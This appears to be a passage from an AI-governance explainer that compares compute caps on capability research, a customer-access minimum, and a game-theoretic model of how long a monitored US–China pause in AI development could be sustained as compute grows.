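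Limiting every lab to the same share of its chips could also protect the largest labs from competition. A lab with 1.7 million chips could use 85,000 for capability research under a 5 percent limit, while one with 600,000 could use only 30,000. If an important experiment needed 60,000 chips, only the larger lab could run it at full size.

The customer minimum might spread power more widely, because people outside the labs would get more use of the models. IFP worries that automated research could create a growing gap between the models a lab uses internally and the ones it offers the public. But the minimum wouldn't close that gap if the lab could keep its newest model to itself.

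### What happens as compute grows during an agreement?

An international agreement would bring in the foreign rivals that a domestic rule leaves out, but it could become harder to maintain over time. Gan models a pause between two countries that keep buying chips:

1. Both countries stop capability research, and their compute continues to double every six months.
2. If the country that is behind secretly resumes, the leader has until it catches up to notice and respond.
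3. With more chips, the follower catches up faster. It would need 12 months at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years later.
4. The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. Eventually the monitoring costs more than a country gains from cooperating.

In his example, the countries can sustain the pause until about month 19. If both also commit to matching, verified safety research, they can sustain it until about month 25. Halving the cost of monitoring would instead extend the original pause to about month 32, while doubling it would make cooperation impossible from the start. Even when cooperation is possible, racing remains a stable outcome if each country expects the other to race.

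These dates depend on Gan's assumptions about what the countries want and what monitoring costs. They are still a reason for concern about the pause in *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an agreement between the United States and China. That pause lasts from 2035 to 2040, almost twice as long as the longest of Gan's three periods, so the countries would need cheaper monitoring, faster responses or slower growth in compute to sustain it.

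One remedy the AI Futures Project has considered is modifying chips so that they can run finished models but not train new ones. Another, which it calls "mutually assured compute destruction", is aimed at the compute overhang that an agreement would build up. Both would take preparation. Without it, the group thinks each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, which would cut off service to customers as well as researchers.
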